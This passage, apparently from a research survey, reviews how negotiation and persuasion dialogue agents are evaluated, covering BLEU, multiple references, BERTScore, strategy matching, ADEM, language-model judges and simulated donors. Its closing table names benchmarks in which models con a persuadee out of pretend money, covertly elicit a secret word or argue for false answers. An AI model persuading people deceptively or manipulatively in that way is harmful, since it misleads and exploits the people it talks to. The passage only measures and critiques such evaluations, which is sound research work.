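3. Sharing more of these sequences doesn't reliably make a reply more valid, or better as a move in a negotiation.

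If all three are true, a higher BLEU score is poor evidence that a system gives better replies. The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) makes essentially this argument when it calls comparison with a reference ineffective for dialogue. Researchers often call the variety of valid replies the "one-to-many" problem.

Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, provide good evidence for this variety in everyday conversation. They gave crowd workers unfinished conversations and asked for four different ways to continue each one. Other workers rated a sample of these new replies together with the originals, and judged 92% of the new replies and 95% of the originals appropriate or very appropriate. For example, when someone calls the emergency services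 to report a break-in, the recorded answer is "When was this break-in?", but "Was anything stolen?" is just as good.

Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016), in *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, showed people a conversation and five possible next lines, of which one was the recorded line and four came from elsewhere in the same dataset. Crowd workers picked the recorded line 74% of the time for Twitter conversations, 66% for films and 53% for technical support, where guessing would give 20%. People therefore often find another line at least as plausible as the real one, even when it comes from an unrelated conversation.

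Lack of technical knowledge is part of the explanation, though. Computer science students who knew the technical terms got 84% on the support conversations. People also do much better than chance, so the context clearly rules out many replies.

The number of valid replies varies over a negotiation. If a buyer asks how old the kit is, the seller needs to give one particular fact, but if the buyer offers 30 dollars, the seller could reasonably refuse, make a counter-offer, ask about pick-up or, if in a hurry, accept. Replies to offers also decide the price, so the range of valid replies is probably widest where the choice matters most.

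Premise 2 follows from the formula. The formula also gives every token the same weight, so a matching full stop counts as much as a matching price. Liu and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether good replies nonetheless tend to share more with the reference than bad ones do.

### Liu and colleagues' test

Liu and colleagues used two datasets of conversations between people. One contained casual exchanges on Twitter. The other, the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, came from chat rooms where people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system.

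They took 20 conversations from each dataset and collected five possible next replies to each conversation. One was a random line from elsewhere in the data, one was written by a person, and three came from dialogue systems. Two of these systems retrieved an existing line, one by matching keywords and the other with a neural network, and the third generated a new line.

Twenty-five volunteers from the researchers' computer science department then rated how appropriate each of the 200 replies was, from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues excluded two volunteers who agreed poorly with the others. They then calculated the correlation between the remaining volunteers' ratings and each version of BLEU, with the recorded reply as the only reference. These are the Spearman correlations:

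| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Other half of the volunteers | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The bottom row compares the ratings of two randomly chosen groups of volunteers. The groups agreed almost perfectly, so inconsistent raters can't be the reason for BLEU's poor results. The replies also differed enough to tell apart, since they ranged from random lines to human ones. Two good negotiation agents would be harder to distinguish.

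The BLEU-4 figures are even weaker than they look. Almost no reply shared a four-token sequence with its reference, and only four replies scored meaningfully above zero. Smoothing produced the other scores, which were tiny and mostly reflected matching words and word pairs, so BLEU-4 was in effect a noisier version of BLEU-2. With Pearson correlation, BLEU-4's result on Twitter falls to 0.14.

When Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words such as "the", BLEU-2's correlation with human ratings on Twitter fell from 0.36 to 0.20, so a good part of that correlation had come from tokens that carry little meaning. Twitter replies similar in length to the reference also had a higher average BLEU-2 than the others (0.074 compared with 0.042), but the volunteers rated the two groups almost the same (2.66 and 2.57).

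Liu and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that BLEU and the other scores they tested have no correlation with human judgement on the Ubuntu data. A safer conclusion is that the correlation is weak at best. With 100 replies, a measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value of up to about 0.3, and the estimate is even less certain because the replies came from only 20 conversations.

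Gupta and colleagues later found a similar result with more data. Crowd workers rated five replies to each of 100 everyday conversations. The Spearman correlation between their ratings and single-reference BLEU was 0.03 for both BLEU-2 and BLEU-4, and the Pearson correlations were 0.18 and 0.14. Adding references raised all four correlations.

None of these conversations was a negotiation. The raters judged whether a reply was appropriate, which is an easier standard to meet than whether it was a good move. For example, "I can do that" is an appropriate answer to an offer of 30 dollars, even if accepting is a bad move. Even a score that tracked appropriateness perfectly would therefore not measure how good an agent's strategy was.

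### Do the errors average out?

A defender of BLEU could answer that nobody uses it to judge single replies. The CraigslistBargain test set has 656 dialogues, which contain roughly 3,000 lines by sellers. Some good replies will score unfairly low because the recorded seller phrased things differently, but this happens to every system, and the differences should even out over thousands of replies.

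Evidence from machine translation gives this objection some support. Reiter reviewed 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations, reported in 34 papers. For machine translation, the correlations were poor for single texts, but most were at least 0.70 for whole systems. For systems that generate text from something other than a source text in another language, the correlations were poor for both single texts and whole systems.

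Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015), in *deltaBLEU*, tested the objection on conversation. Crowd workers rated seven systems' replies to 2,114 test messages from Twitter. Galley and colleagues then compared pairs of systems on batches of 100 replies rather than on single replies. With one reference, the difference in BLEU between two systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the difference in their ratings (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.34).

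Averaging helps to some extent. *On the Use of Linguistic Features for the Evaluation of Generative Dialogue* (2021) reports that even Galley and colleagues' improved version of BLEU had a correlation below 0.1 on single replies, compared with about 0.48 on batches of 100. Still, 0.26 is low for a score that researchers use to choose between systems. Batches of several thousand replies might correlate better, but Galley and colleagues couldn't test this because they would have had too few batches to compare.

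Averaging also removes only random errors. If one system's style matches the references more often for reasons unrelated to quality, a larger test set measures that advantage more precisely without removing it. Gupta and colleagues warn that a single reference may favour systems that write generic replies made of common words. In a negotiation, generic replies include "I can do that", so this bias could favour sellers who concede. If so, BLEU would be worst at detecting the tendency to accept unfair offers too readily, which Zhou and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues both found in their weaker systems.

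### When one reference works better

Premise 3 isn't true of every kind of text. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 889 requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see answers from two language models and choose the better one. For each request, they had a strong model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a reference answer, and they predicted that the user would prefer whichever answer had the higher BLEU score. With a single reference, they were right more than 72% of the time. A model trained on human preferences was right 76.7% of the time.

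Part of this success comes from length, since always choosing the longer answer was right 65.1% of the time. But Chang and colleagues also found that matching sequences often contained required facts or formatting. One user asked for the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English, and the better answer shared the figure of 6.1 billion and the two language headings with the reference. Overlap with another good answer is informative when a good answer needs specific content or formatting.

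The quality of the reference mattered too. With answers from a very small language model as references, the prediction was right only 60.9% of the time, which is worse than predicting from length. This matters for CraigslistBargain because its references come from crowd workers who were pretending to be sellers. Some bargained well and others gave in at once, but a system gets the same credit for matching either.

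BLEU may also be more suitable when the content of a reply is already fixed. If one component of a seller agent sets the asking price at 38.40 and includes an offer of delivery, the component that words the reply has much less freedom, and its task is closer to translation. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better in such cases but had no evidence for it. Researchers still use BLEU for this purpose; *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026), for example, scores sentences that models write from a fixed meaning. Such a test could show whether the seller expressed its decision clearly, but not whether the decision was good.

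*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends BLEU only when there are several different references and the task leaves little room for variety. Negotiation with one recorded reply meets neither condition. The problem may get worse as systems improve. *References Matter* (2025), a study of automatic summaries, found that reference-based scores generally matched human judgments less closely for summaries by language models than for those by older systems.

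### BLEU in the two negotiation papers

Zhou et al. and Joshi et al. both calculated BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100, for five sellers that buyers also rated from 1 to 5.

| Study | System | BLEU | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | FeHED without strategy tracking | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| | HED | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| | FeHED | 20.6 | 2.6 |
| | FeHED without act tracking | 20.3 | 2.5 |
| | HED+RNN | 20.3 | 2.3 |
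| Joshi and colleagues | DialoGraph | 24.7 | 3.58 |
| | HED+Transformer | 24.4 | 3.50 |
| | FeHED | 23.7 | 3.30 |
| | HED+RNN | 22.5 | 2.81 |
| | HED | 20.9 | 2.50 |

In Zhou and colleagues' study, the two systems with the highest BLEU scores were the two that buyers found least persuasive. In Joshi and colleagues' study, the order by BLEU and the order by persuasiveness are exactly the same. The Spearman correlations between BLEU and the buyers' other ratings, and between BLEU and the average sale price, also differ between the studies:

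| BLEU compared with | Zhou and colleagues | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | −0.56 | 1.00 |
| Coherence | −0.21 | 0.90 |
| Naturalness | −0.39 | −0.05 |
| Sale price | 0.05 | 0.80 |

We can't conclude from the earlier paper alone that BLEU is useless or even misleading for negotiation, or from the later one alone that it works very well.

The BLEU scores in Zhou and colleagues' study differ by at most 0.6 points out of 100, and Zhou and colleagues call FeHED's score "comparable" to HED's. The correlation of −0.56 depends on how BLEU ranks the systems, and that ranking could easily have been different. Even if the ranking were certain, ranking five systems at random would produce a correlation at least this far from zero 40% of the time. The correlation between BLEU and the persuasiveness ratings from people who only read the transcripts is exactly 0.

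This study shows that BLEU can miss large differences. FeHED and HED differed by 0.8 points in persuasiveness, which is too large to attribute to chance, and by 0.22 in the sale price ratio, but by only 0.2 points in BLEU. On the task of asking for charity donations, FeHED had the lowest BLEU of the seven systems tested, at 13.5, and HED had the highest, at 14.1. Yet FeHED did better than HED on all four measures of whether it chose the same persuasion strategies as people. Without ratings for this task, we can't tell which system was better.

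The perfect match in Joshi and colleagues' study is more impressive, because five systems have 120 possible orders and a random one would match the persuasiveness ratings less than 1% of the time. The BLEU scores also span 3.8 points, which makes their order more meaningful. The two orders may match because all five systems have the same basic design and differ only in how they track the tactics used so far. A system that tracks them better may both write more like the recorded sellers and bargain more persuasively.

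But this match is probably partly luck. The ratings of the top three systems differ by at most 0.28 points, with only about 20 conversations each, so another group of buyers could easily have ranked them differently. The 1.00 is also the most striking of the eight correlations in the table, and the more correlations we calculate, the more likely one is to look impressive by chance. The more reliable result is that HED and HED+RNN did worse than the other three systems on both measures.

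Naturalness seems to be an exception, because HED had the lowest BLEU score and the highest naturalness rating, 4.50. Across the other four systems, the correlation between BLEU and naturalness is 0.95. The exception therefore depends on HED's average rating, which may come from only two buyers.

Five systems are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A Pearson correlation of 0.80 across five systems is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.99. Reiter excluded studies with fewer than five systems from his review because a Spearman correlation can't be statistically significant with fewer, so both papers only just meet his minimum. Researchers would need about 29 systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

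*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) shows how unstable such small comparisons are, even in machine translation. For German-to-English systems, BLEU scores correlated perfectly with human judgments across the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation was −1 across the top four, which include three of the same systems.

Outliers can also make BLEU look better than it is. For English to Kazakh translation, BLEU's correlation with human judgement was 0.85 across eleven systems but fell to 0.58 when Mathur and colleagues removed two outliers. HED and HED+RNN may have had a similar effect in Joshi and colleagues' study.

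The two papers' results shouldn't be combined into one set of ten systems, because systems with the same name differ between the papers. FeHED scored 20.6 in one and 23.7 in the other. Besides rebuilding FeHED, Joshi and colleagues replaced the prices with placeholders and left out conversations with fewer than five turns. Any of these changes could have affected the score, as could a different program for calculating it.

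Neither paper tested whether individual replies with higher BLEU scores were more persuasive or led to better prices. Such evidence is rare. In Reiter's review, only one paper compared the BLEU scores of whole systems with how well people did a task using the systems' output, and all of its correlations were low or negative.

### Replies without consequences

Even with better references, BLEU can't measure how a system's reply affects the rest of the conversation. To calculate the score, a program gives the system a recorded conversation up to one of the seller's turns and compares the system's next line with the recorded one. It then replaces the system's line with the human seller's and moves on to the next turn.

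Suppose the recorded buyer offers 30 dollars, the seller asks for 38.40, the buyer offers 35, and the seller says, "I could do 37." A system that answers the first offer with "I can do that" has sold the kit for 30. But the BLEU test then gives it the recorded conversation, in which the seller refused and the buyer raised the offer to 35. If the system now writes "I could do 37", it gets full marks for that turn. Accepting 30 would have decided the negotiation, but in the test it lowers the score of only one of the two replies.

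A system can also lose points for a plan that would have worked. A seller who responds to a 30-dollar offer by asking when the buyer could collect the kit may be preparing to trade quick collection for a better price. The buyer never gets to answer in the test, so the plan can't succeed, and the question scores low if the recorded seller named a price instead.

Like static evaluation by human raters, BLEU misses repetition. Joshi and colleagues found that HED tended to repeat itself, but neither method detects this because the recorded history never includes HED's earlier lines.

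## More references, similarity of meaning and matching of strategy

Researchers have tried to fix reference-based scoring by collecting more references, comparing meanings or strategies instead of words, and training programs to predict human ratings. Each method addresses part of the objection to using a single reference, but none was designed to tell a good price from a bad one.

### Collecting more references

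When many replies are valid, one remedy is to collect more references. Gupta and colleagues compare a system's reply with five references, the recorded one and four written by crowd workers, and keep the highest score. In one example, a diner asks for the bill and a system answers, "sure, i'll grab it and be right with you". In the recorded reply, the waiter asks how everything was, so the system's BLEU-2 score is only 0.03. With the four extra references, which include "i'll be right back with it", the score rises to 0.33.

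Across all the replies that people had rated, the Spearman correlation with the ratings rose from 0.03 to 0.21 for BLEU-2 and from 0.03 to 0.22 for BLEU-4. Most of the gain came from the first three to five references, and references beyond about the eighth added little.

The extra references also corrected the ranking of replies written by people. With only the recorded reply as a reference, human replies had a lower BLEU-2 score (0.051) than three of the four dialogue systems. With several references, human replies scored 0.164 and the best system scored 0.106. These scores may exaggerate the improvement, because the human replies came from the same pool as the new references. Apparently one worker wrote all four replies in the pool for each conversation, and people tend to reuse their own phrases.

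Paying people to write replies is expensive. Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015), in *ΔBLEU*, instead searched 29 million Twitter exchanges for ones that resembled each test exchange, and used their replies as references. Some of these replies didn't fit the test exchange at all, so five crowd workers rated each one, and the researchers converted the ratings into weights from −1 to 1. A remark about the weather in Russia, for example, got −0.7. The resulting score, ΔBLEU, gives each matching word sequence the weight of the best reference that contains it, so a reply loses credit for sequences that occur only in bad references.

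| Score | References | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Recorded reply only | 0.26 |
| BLEU | Those with a weight of at least 0.6 | 0.34 |
| BLEU | All | 0.32 |
| ΔBLEU | All | 0.48 |

These are Spearman correlations for batches of 100 replies. Adding the poorer references improved the correlation for ΔBLEU but not for ordinary BLEU, because ordinary BLEU treats all references as equally good.

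The weights would matter even more in a negotiation. Suppose one seller in five would answer an offer of 30 dollars for the tyre kit with "I can do that". A single reference would be this reply 20% of the time. With references from five different sellers, at least one would be this reply 67% of the time, and a system that gave in with the same words would then get a perfect score. Extra references make the scores of good counter-offers fairer, but they also give high scores to more bad concessions.

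Weights could prevent this if raters gave the concession a negative weight. But Galley and colleagues' raters judged whether a reply was relevant, and accepting an offer is a relevant reply. In a negotiation, raters would have to judge how well the seller was bargaining, which is harder and may require knowing the seller's lowest price.

### Comparing meanings

Another fix keeps the single reference but gives credit for similar meanings. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference.

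BERTScore uses a pretrained language model such as BERT to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also depends on the surrounding words. The program then calculates the cosine similarity between every token in the reply and every token in the reference, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. From these it calculates three scores:

recall = average, over the reference's tokens, of each one's highest similarity to a token in the reply

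precision = average, over the reply's tokens, of each one's highest similarity to a token in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall falls if the reply leaves out something in the reference, and precision falls if the reply adds something. Researchers usually quote F1, which combines the two. Even unrelated sentences get fairly high scores, so Zhang and colleagues suggest subtracting the average score b of randomly paired sentences and dividing by 1 − b. This rescaling makes the scores easier to read without changing their order.

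In the earlier BLEU example, one reply copied the reference but offered 30 dollars instead of 38.4. If we treat each price as one token, 12 of the 13 tokens have an almost perfect match. (The match isn't quite perfect because their vectors depend slightly on the price.) Precision, recall and F1 are then all about

(12 + s) / 13

where s is the similarity between the vectors for 38.4 and 30. Even if s were 0, the score would be 0.92. It is probably much higher, since both tokens are prices in the same position in the same sentence. BERTScore therefore has nearly the same weakness as BLEU here, and may be even more lenient, because BLEU at least treats a wrong price as a complete mismatch.

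Zhang and colleagues offer an option that helps a little by giving each token a weight of −log(the share of references that contain it), so that rare tokens count for more. If 38.4 occurs in 3 of 3,000 references, its weight is 6.9, while a word that occurs in half of them gets 0.7. If the other 12 tokens have an average weight of 2, the price would determine about 22% of the recall score instead of 8%. But the score still doesn't account for which price is better for the seller, and an offer of 39 dollars would lose points because it differs from 38.4.

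The main evidence for BERTScore comes from translation and image captions. For 16 systems that translate German into English, its correlation with human judgement was 0.999, compared with 0.971 for BLEU. For five systems that translate from Turkish, however, its correlation was 0.499, lower than BLEU's 0.657.

Gupta and colleagues tested an older metric on conversation. Like BERTScore, it matches each word with its closest counterpart, but it gives a word the same vector in every sentence. With one reference, its Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.13, compared with 0.03 for BLEU-2. With five references, it was 0.24, compared with 0.21. Comparing meanings helped more with one reference than with five, and adding references improved both metrics.

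Joshi and colleagues used BERTScore to evaluate DialoGraph because BLEU "assumes only one possible response", and they write that BERTScore alleviates this problem. It does so only when a reply paraphrases the recorded one. A refusal and a counter-offer mean different things, so a good counter-offer can still lose points if the recorded reply is a refusal.

In this study, BERTScore puts the five sellers in the same order as BLEU, with scores from 28.1 for DialoGraph down to 22.1 for HED, so we can't use the results to argue that BERTScore ranks sellers better. It does separate HED and HED+RNN, which got the worst prices, more clearly from the other three, with a gap of 4.2 points compared with 1.2 for BLEU.

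DialoGraph's higher BERTScore than HED's may not reflect better tactics. When Joshi and colleagues removed all information about strategies and dialogue acts from DialoGraph, its score fell by only 1.1 points, from 27.4 to 26.3. This reduced version should be very similar to HED, which scored 22.1. Something else, perhaps a detail of the training, must account for most of the difference.

### Matching strategies

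A reply's wording matters less if we compare only its tactics. "I'll drop it off tonight" and "delivery is on me" share no words, but both offer delivery. Zhou and colleagues calculated three scores based on their sellers' tactics.

The first score, strategy accuracy, measures how well a system predicts which strategies the recorded seller used next. For the other two, a program labels the strategies in the system's reply and compares them with the recorded seller's. The widened version also accepts strategies from other dialogues in which the previous two turns were similar. This is like adding references, except that nobody has to write new ones.

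| Score (%) | FeHED | HED | Correlation with persuasiveness | Correlation with sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted strategies | 61.9 | 38.4 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Strategies in the written reply | 49.6 | 36.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Same, with the widened set | 59.3 | 51.2 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| BLEU | 20.6 | 20.8 | −0.56 | 0.05 |

The Spearman correlations use the published averages for the five sellers that buyers rated. The strategy scores show a large difference between FeHED and HED that BLEU does not, and they correlate much more strongly with the buyers' ratings.

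The most striking comparison, 61.9% against 38.4%, uses a modified HED rather than the seller that buyers dealt with. HED doesn't predict strategies, so Zhou and colleagues replaced the part that writes its replies with a strategy predictor and retrained it. The figures for written replies are closer to what buyers experienced, and there FeHED leads by 12.7 points, or 8.1 with the widened set. So over a third of HED's apparent shortfall on written replies came from using strategies that other people had used in similar situations.

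Some of the strategies are also hardly strategies. According to Joshi and colleagues, the program that labels them relies on 21 features, many of which are counts of certain kinds of words. The most common in the training data is the first-person singular, such as "I" or "my", which occurs 26,121 times, while offering a trade occurs 883 times. A system can therefore match much of what the recorded seller did by writing "I" and sounding positive.

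HED+RNN had an accuracy of 57.2%, far above HED's 38.4%, but their F1 scores were practically the same, at 15.5 and 15.6. This may be because F1, as calculated here, gives no credit for correctly predicting that a strategy is absent.

The results don't carry over well to the later study either. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, FeHED predicted strategies worse than HED+RNN, with a weighted F1 of 36.3 against 42.4, but buyers found FeHED more persuasive and it sold at much better prices.

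Strategy scores also don't account for differences in price. "I could go down to 30" and "I could go down to 38.4" both propose a price and hedge with "could", so they would get the same labels and the same score.

### When the recorded seller bargained badly

All these scores are higher when a system imitates the recorded person, whether or not that person is worth imitating. Zhan and colleagues make a related point about training, writing that supervised learning "only aims to mimic the average human behavior". The scores have the same limitation, so a system that bargained better than the workers in CraigslistBargain would lose points whenever its tactics differed from theirs.

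The same is true of persuasion. In Persuasion for Good, 46% of the persuadees donated nothing, so many of the recorded strategies come from attempts that failed.

Widening the accepted set doesn't solve this, because it adds the strategies of bad negotiators as well as good ones. Researchers could instead accept only strategies from dialogues that ended well for the seller, or weight strategies by the sale price, much as ΔBLEU weights its references. But a seller may get a good price because the buyer was generous, and this method would then reward whatever strategy the seller used. It would work better with many dialogues for each situation, so that differences between buyers could average out.

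Imitation scores still have a good use. Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether explicitly tracking earlier tactics helps a system predict what people do next. What people did is the right reference for that question, even when they bargained badly. The recorded seller's mistakes become a problem only when we treat the score as a measure of bargaining skill.

### Training a score on human ratings

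Unlike the repairs so far, which use a definition of similarity set in advance, a trained measure learns what counts as similar from replies that people have rated. The best-known early example for conversation is ADEM, which Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*. For a set of Twitter conversations, they collected 4,104 replies from two retrieval systems, a system that generates new text, and people. A crowd worker rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5.

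ADEM turns the conversation so far, the reference and the reply into vectors c, r and x, and calculates

score = (cᵀMx + rᵀNx − α) / β

The program learns the weights in tables M and N by making its scores as close as possible to the human ratings, while α and β keep the scores roughly between 1 and 5. The first term measures how well the reply fits the conversation, and the second measures how well it fits the reference. A reply can therefore score well without resembling the reference, which in principle addresses most objections to BLEU.

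On new conversations, ADEM's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.43, compared with 0.05 for BLEU-2. But the replies came from the same four sources as the training replies, and researchers need a measure that works on the system they have just built. Lowe and colleagues therefore retrained ADEM four times, leaving out one source each time, and tested it on replies from the omitted source. The average correlation was 0.15, and for one of the retrieval systems it was 0.03.

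One likely reason is that ADEM had partly learned to recognize the sources. People rated the human replies highest and the retrieved ones lowest, so a program that can tell them apart will predict the ratings fairly well even if it can't judge a reply's quality. The drop to 0.15 is also hard to interpret because replies from a single source differ less in quality. The correlation would probably have fallen somewhat even if ADEM had seen that source in training.

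*Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) tested the metric on recorded Twitter replies that people had rated at least 4 out of 5 on average, and on altered versions of those replies.

| Reply | Average ADEM score |
|---|---|
| The recorded reply | 2.75 |
| The same words in reverse order | 2.75 |
| Only the nouns | 2.73 |
| The conversation so far, repeated back | 3.03 |
| "fantastic! how are you?" in every conversation | 3.18 |

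A measure isn't much use if it scores the same cheerful question, repeated in every conversation, higher than replies that people liked. The standard deviation of the scores was only about 0.3 to 0.4 in each case, so ADEM gave almost everything a middling score. Lowe and colleagues had also noticed this tendency. They blame the training method, which penalizes large errors so heavily that predictions near the average are safest. Sai and colleagues add that ADEM's formula favors very similar vectors for different replies.

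Zhang and colleagues chose not to train BERTScore on ratings, because a measure trained that way needs expensive new ratings for each dataset and may not work elsewhere. The choice of ratings also matters in negotiation, since a measure trained on ratings of appropriateness or on buyers' opinions might score concessions highly. Lowe and colleagues also warn that people often rate generic replies highly.

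### Reference-based scores in recent work

Zhan and colleagues' 2024 survey still lists BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L, but the negotiation study it cites for them dates from 2017. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The survey also describes a 2015 persuasion system whose "naturalness" score measured only word-pair overlap with a reference.

Nozue and colleagues took a different approach in their 2026 study of charity persuasion. They report how often a simulated persuadee agreed to donate (83% of the time for their best agent, compared with 76% for the agent with only the ten older strategies), along with human preferences and a model judge's choices. This makes sense because they gave GPT-4o instructions instead of training it on recorded persuaders, so there was no particular reason for its replies to resemble what those persuaders said. One study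 can't show how common this approach is. BLEU is still used in work on wording, such as the 2026 study of sentences written from a fixed meaning.

Removing the reference reply fixes only some of the older method's weaknesses. In a second test, Nozue and colleagues gave their agents 1,000 unfinished persuasion dialogues on 35 subjects, had each agent write one reply, and asked a language model which reply was better. Their agent beat the agent using the older strategies in 35% of comparisons and lost in 26%, and the rest were ties. An agent no longer loses points for departing from a recorded reply, but the test still doesn't include the persuadee's response.

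## Language models as judges and as simulated partners

A language model can replace a person in two evaluation roles. As a judge, it scores a dialogue in place of the third-person rater. As a simulated partner, it plays the buyer or the persuadee in place of the second-person rater.

Researchers can use a language model as a judge or as a simulated partner without using one for both. If a simulated buyer agrees on a price for a tyre kit, a program can read the price without a judge. A model judge can also score conversations between an agent and real people. Studies of persuasion often use both, because a simulated donor has no money to give, so a judge has to decide whether the persuasion worked.

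### A simulated donor, step by step

The 2026 donation study by Nozue and colleagues is a typical example. GPT-4o played the persuadee in 300 cases taken from Persuasion for Good, following a written persona. Each persuadee started at one of five levels of willingness, from very keen to explicitly unwilling.

The persuader, which also ran on GPT-4o, wrote a message and the persuadee replied. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then read the persona and the conversation so far and estimated the persuadee's willingness to donate, again on five levels. It did this ten times per turn. If most of the ten estimates were at the top level, "Donate", the conversation ended as a success. Otherwise it continued, up to a limit of ten turns.

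The ten estimates were probably almost identical, and so less reassuring than they sound, because Nozue and colleagues set the judge's temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to 0. Even with more variation, if GPT-4o-mini tends to mistake politeness for willingness, most of the ten estimates will contain that error.

Simulated persuadees who started out very keen to donate agreed at least 96% of the time, even with an agent that had no list of strategies, so those cases hardly test persuasion. Among the explicitly unwilling, that agent succeeded 8% of the time, the agent with the ten older strategies 34%, and the best agent 50%. Persuading half of such people to donate would be remarkable in real life, and the study had no human persuadees for comparison. Nozue and colleagues had at first told the simulated persuadees to resist, but dropped that instruction because the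 replies became biased and repetitive.

The judge also estimates willingness from what the persuadee writes, and people don't always do what they say. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 42 people playing a game with AI agents in which each side could cooperate or betray the other. When people said they would cooperate, they broke their word 28% of the time. Eight language models predicted each decision. Adding the conversation to the record of earlier decisions raised their accuracy from 76% to 95% when people kept their word, but lowered it from 65% to 17% when they didn't.

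A judge that accepts promises this readily would overestimate donations from real people. This matters less with a simulated persuadee, which never has to pay, but the success rate then measures only how often the persuadee agrees to donate. Nozue and colleagues also point out that a promise of $1 counts as much as one of $100.

### How far a judge agrees with people

*MA2P* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that infers what the persuadee believes and wants, then plans its arguments accordingly. GPT-4o-mini served as both the persuadee and the judge. When GPT-4o-mini was also the persuader, the system raised its success rate from 45% to 79%.

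Two master's students checked the judge, GPT-4o-mini, by comparing pairs of dialogues, one from the plain persuader and one from the new system, without knowing which was which. GPT-4o-mini compared the same pairs, and its agreement with the students, measured by a weighted kappa, was 0.549. In this measure, confusing a win with a loss counted four times as much as confusing either with a tie.

The weighted kappa of 0.549 in the MA2P study is the average of two comparisons, each between the model and one student. This is moderate agreement, and people may not agree with each other much more. Nozue and colleagues' two human annotators reached an ordinary kappa of only 0.375 when they chose the more persuasive dialogue, although weighted and ordinary kappas aren't directly comparable. We don't know how well the MA2P students would have agreed with each other, because each rated a different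 set of 200 pairs.

The check also covers only preferences between dialogues. The students didn't test the judgement that determines the success rate, which is whether the persuadee has agreed. The judge makes this judgement after every turn, up to four times, and one yes counts the dialogue as a success. If each judgement had a 5% chance of being a wrong yes, and the errors were independent, about 19% of four-turn dialogues in which the persuadee never agreed would count as successes.

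Model judges can favour whichever reply comes first. To control for this in their test on unfinished dialogues, Nozue and colleagues showed each pair of replies in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties.

### Checking a self-play result with people

In self-play, an agent talks to a copy of itself. In 2022, Sanders and others built a charity bot by training DialoGPT, a small language model, on Persuasion for Good. One version planned ahead with rollouts like those of Lewis and colleagues, simulating two short continuations of each of two possible replies. In self-play, this version scored higher than the plain one on automatic measures of positive sentiment and intention to donate. Sanders, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) checked this result with people in *Towards a Proper Evaluation of Automated Conversational Systems*.

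In the human evaluation, 30 students each talked to one of the two versions and answered 19 questions. People found the planning version friendlier (p = 0.036) and more confident (p = 0.050), which fits the self-play result. But they were less willing to use it again (p = 0.015). Sanders and colleagues report no significant difference on the two questions about donating.

These p-values overstate the agreement with self-play. Sanders and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction, but reported differences in both. Two-sided tests would double the p-values, to about 0.07 for friendliness and 0.10 for confidence. The reluctance to use the bot again would still be significant on its own, at 0.03, but with 19 questions we'd expect about one such result by chance. After they excluded outliers, 14 people remained in each group, too few to reliably detect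 a difference much smaller than one standard deviation. So the planning version could have raised somewhat more money without producing a significant result.

Several students in both groups complained that the bots were pushy. Sanders and colleagues suspect that planning made the bot more aggressive, as it did with Lewis and colleagues' negotiators. People walked away from those negotiators, but a simulated partner rarely did. Slow replies are another possible explanation. The planning version took 5 to 10 seconds to reply and people rated its speed much lower, but the delay would not affect a copy of the bot acting as the partner.

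### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

If automatic tests measure one general ability to persuade, they should put the same models in roughly the same order. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on fifteen models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Fable-5.1. They adapted the tests so that GPT-4.1-mini played the persuadee in every test and GPT-4o was the judge in those that needed one. The table includes each ranking's correlation with the models' general capability, measured by one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions.

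| Test | What the model has to do | What decides the score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a debatable claim | Persuadee's stated agreement, before and after | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Judge's comparison with a text by GPT-4 | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Change in persuadee's stated intentions | 0.63 |
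| Rewrite Text | Make a text more persuasive | Program trained on human comparisons | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the persuadee to say a secret word without noticing | Share of games won | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant persuadee into a harmless request | Judge's rating of effectiveness | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Con the persuadee out of up to 100 pretend dollars | Dollars given | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Argue for a false answer to a factual question | Share of false answers the persuadee repeats | −0.57 |
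| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a group | Shift in the group's answers | Not calculated |

Seven different models came first on at least one test. Claude-Fable-5.1 came first on two and last on another.

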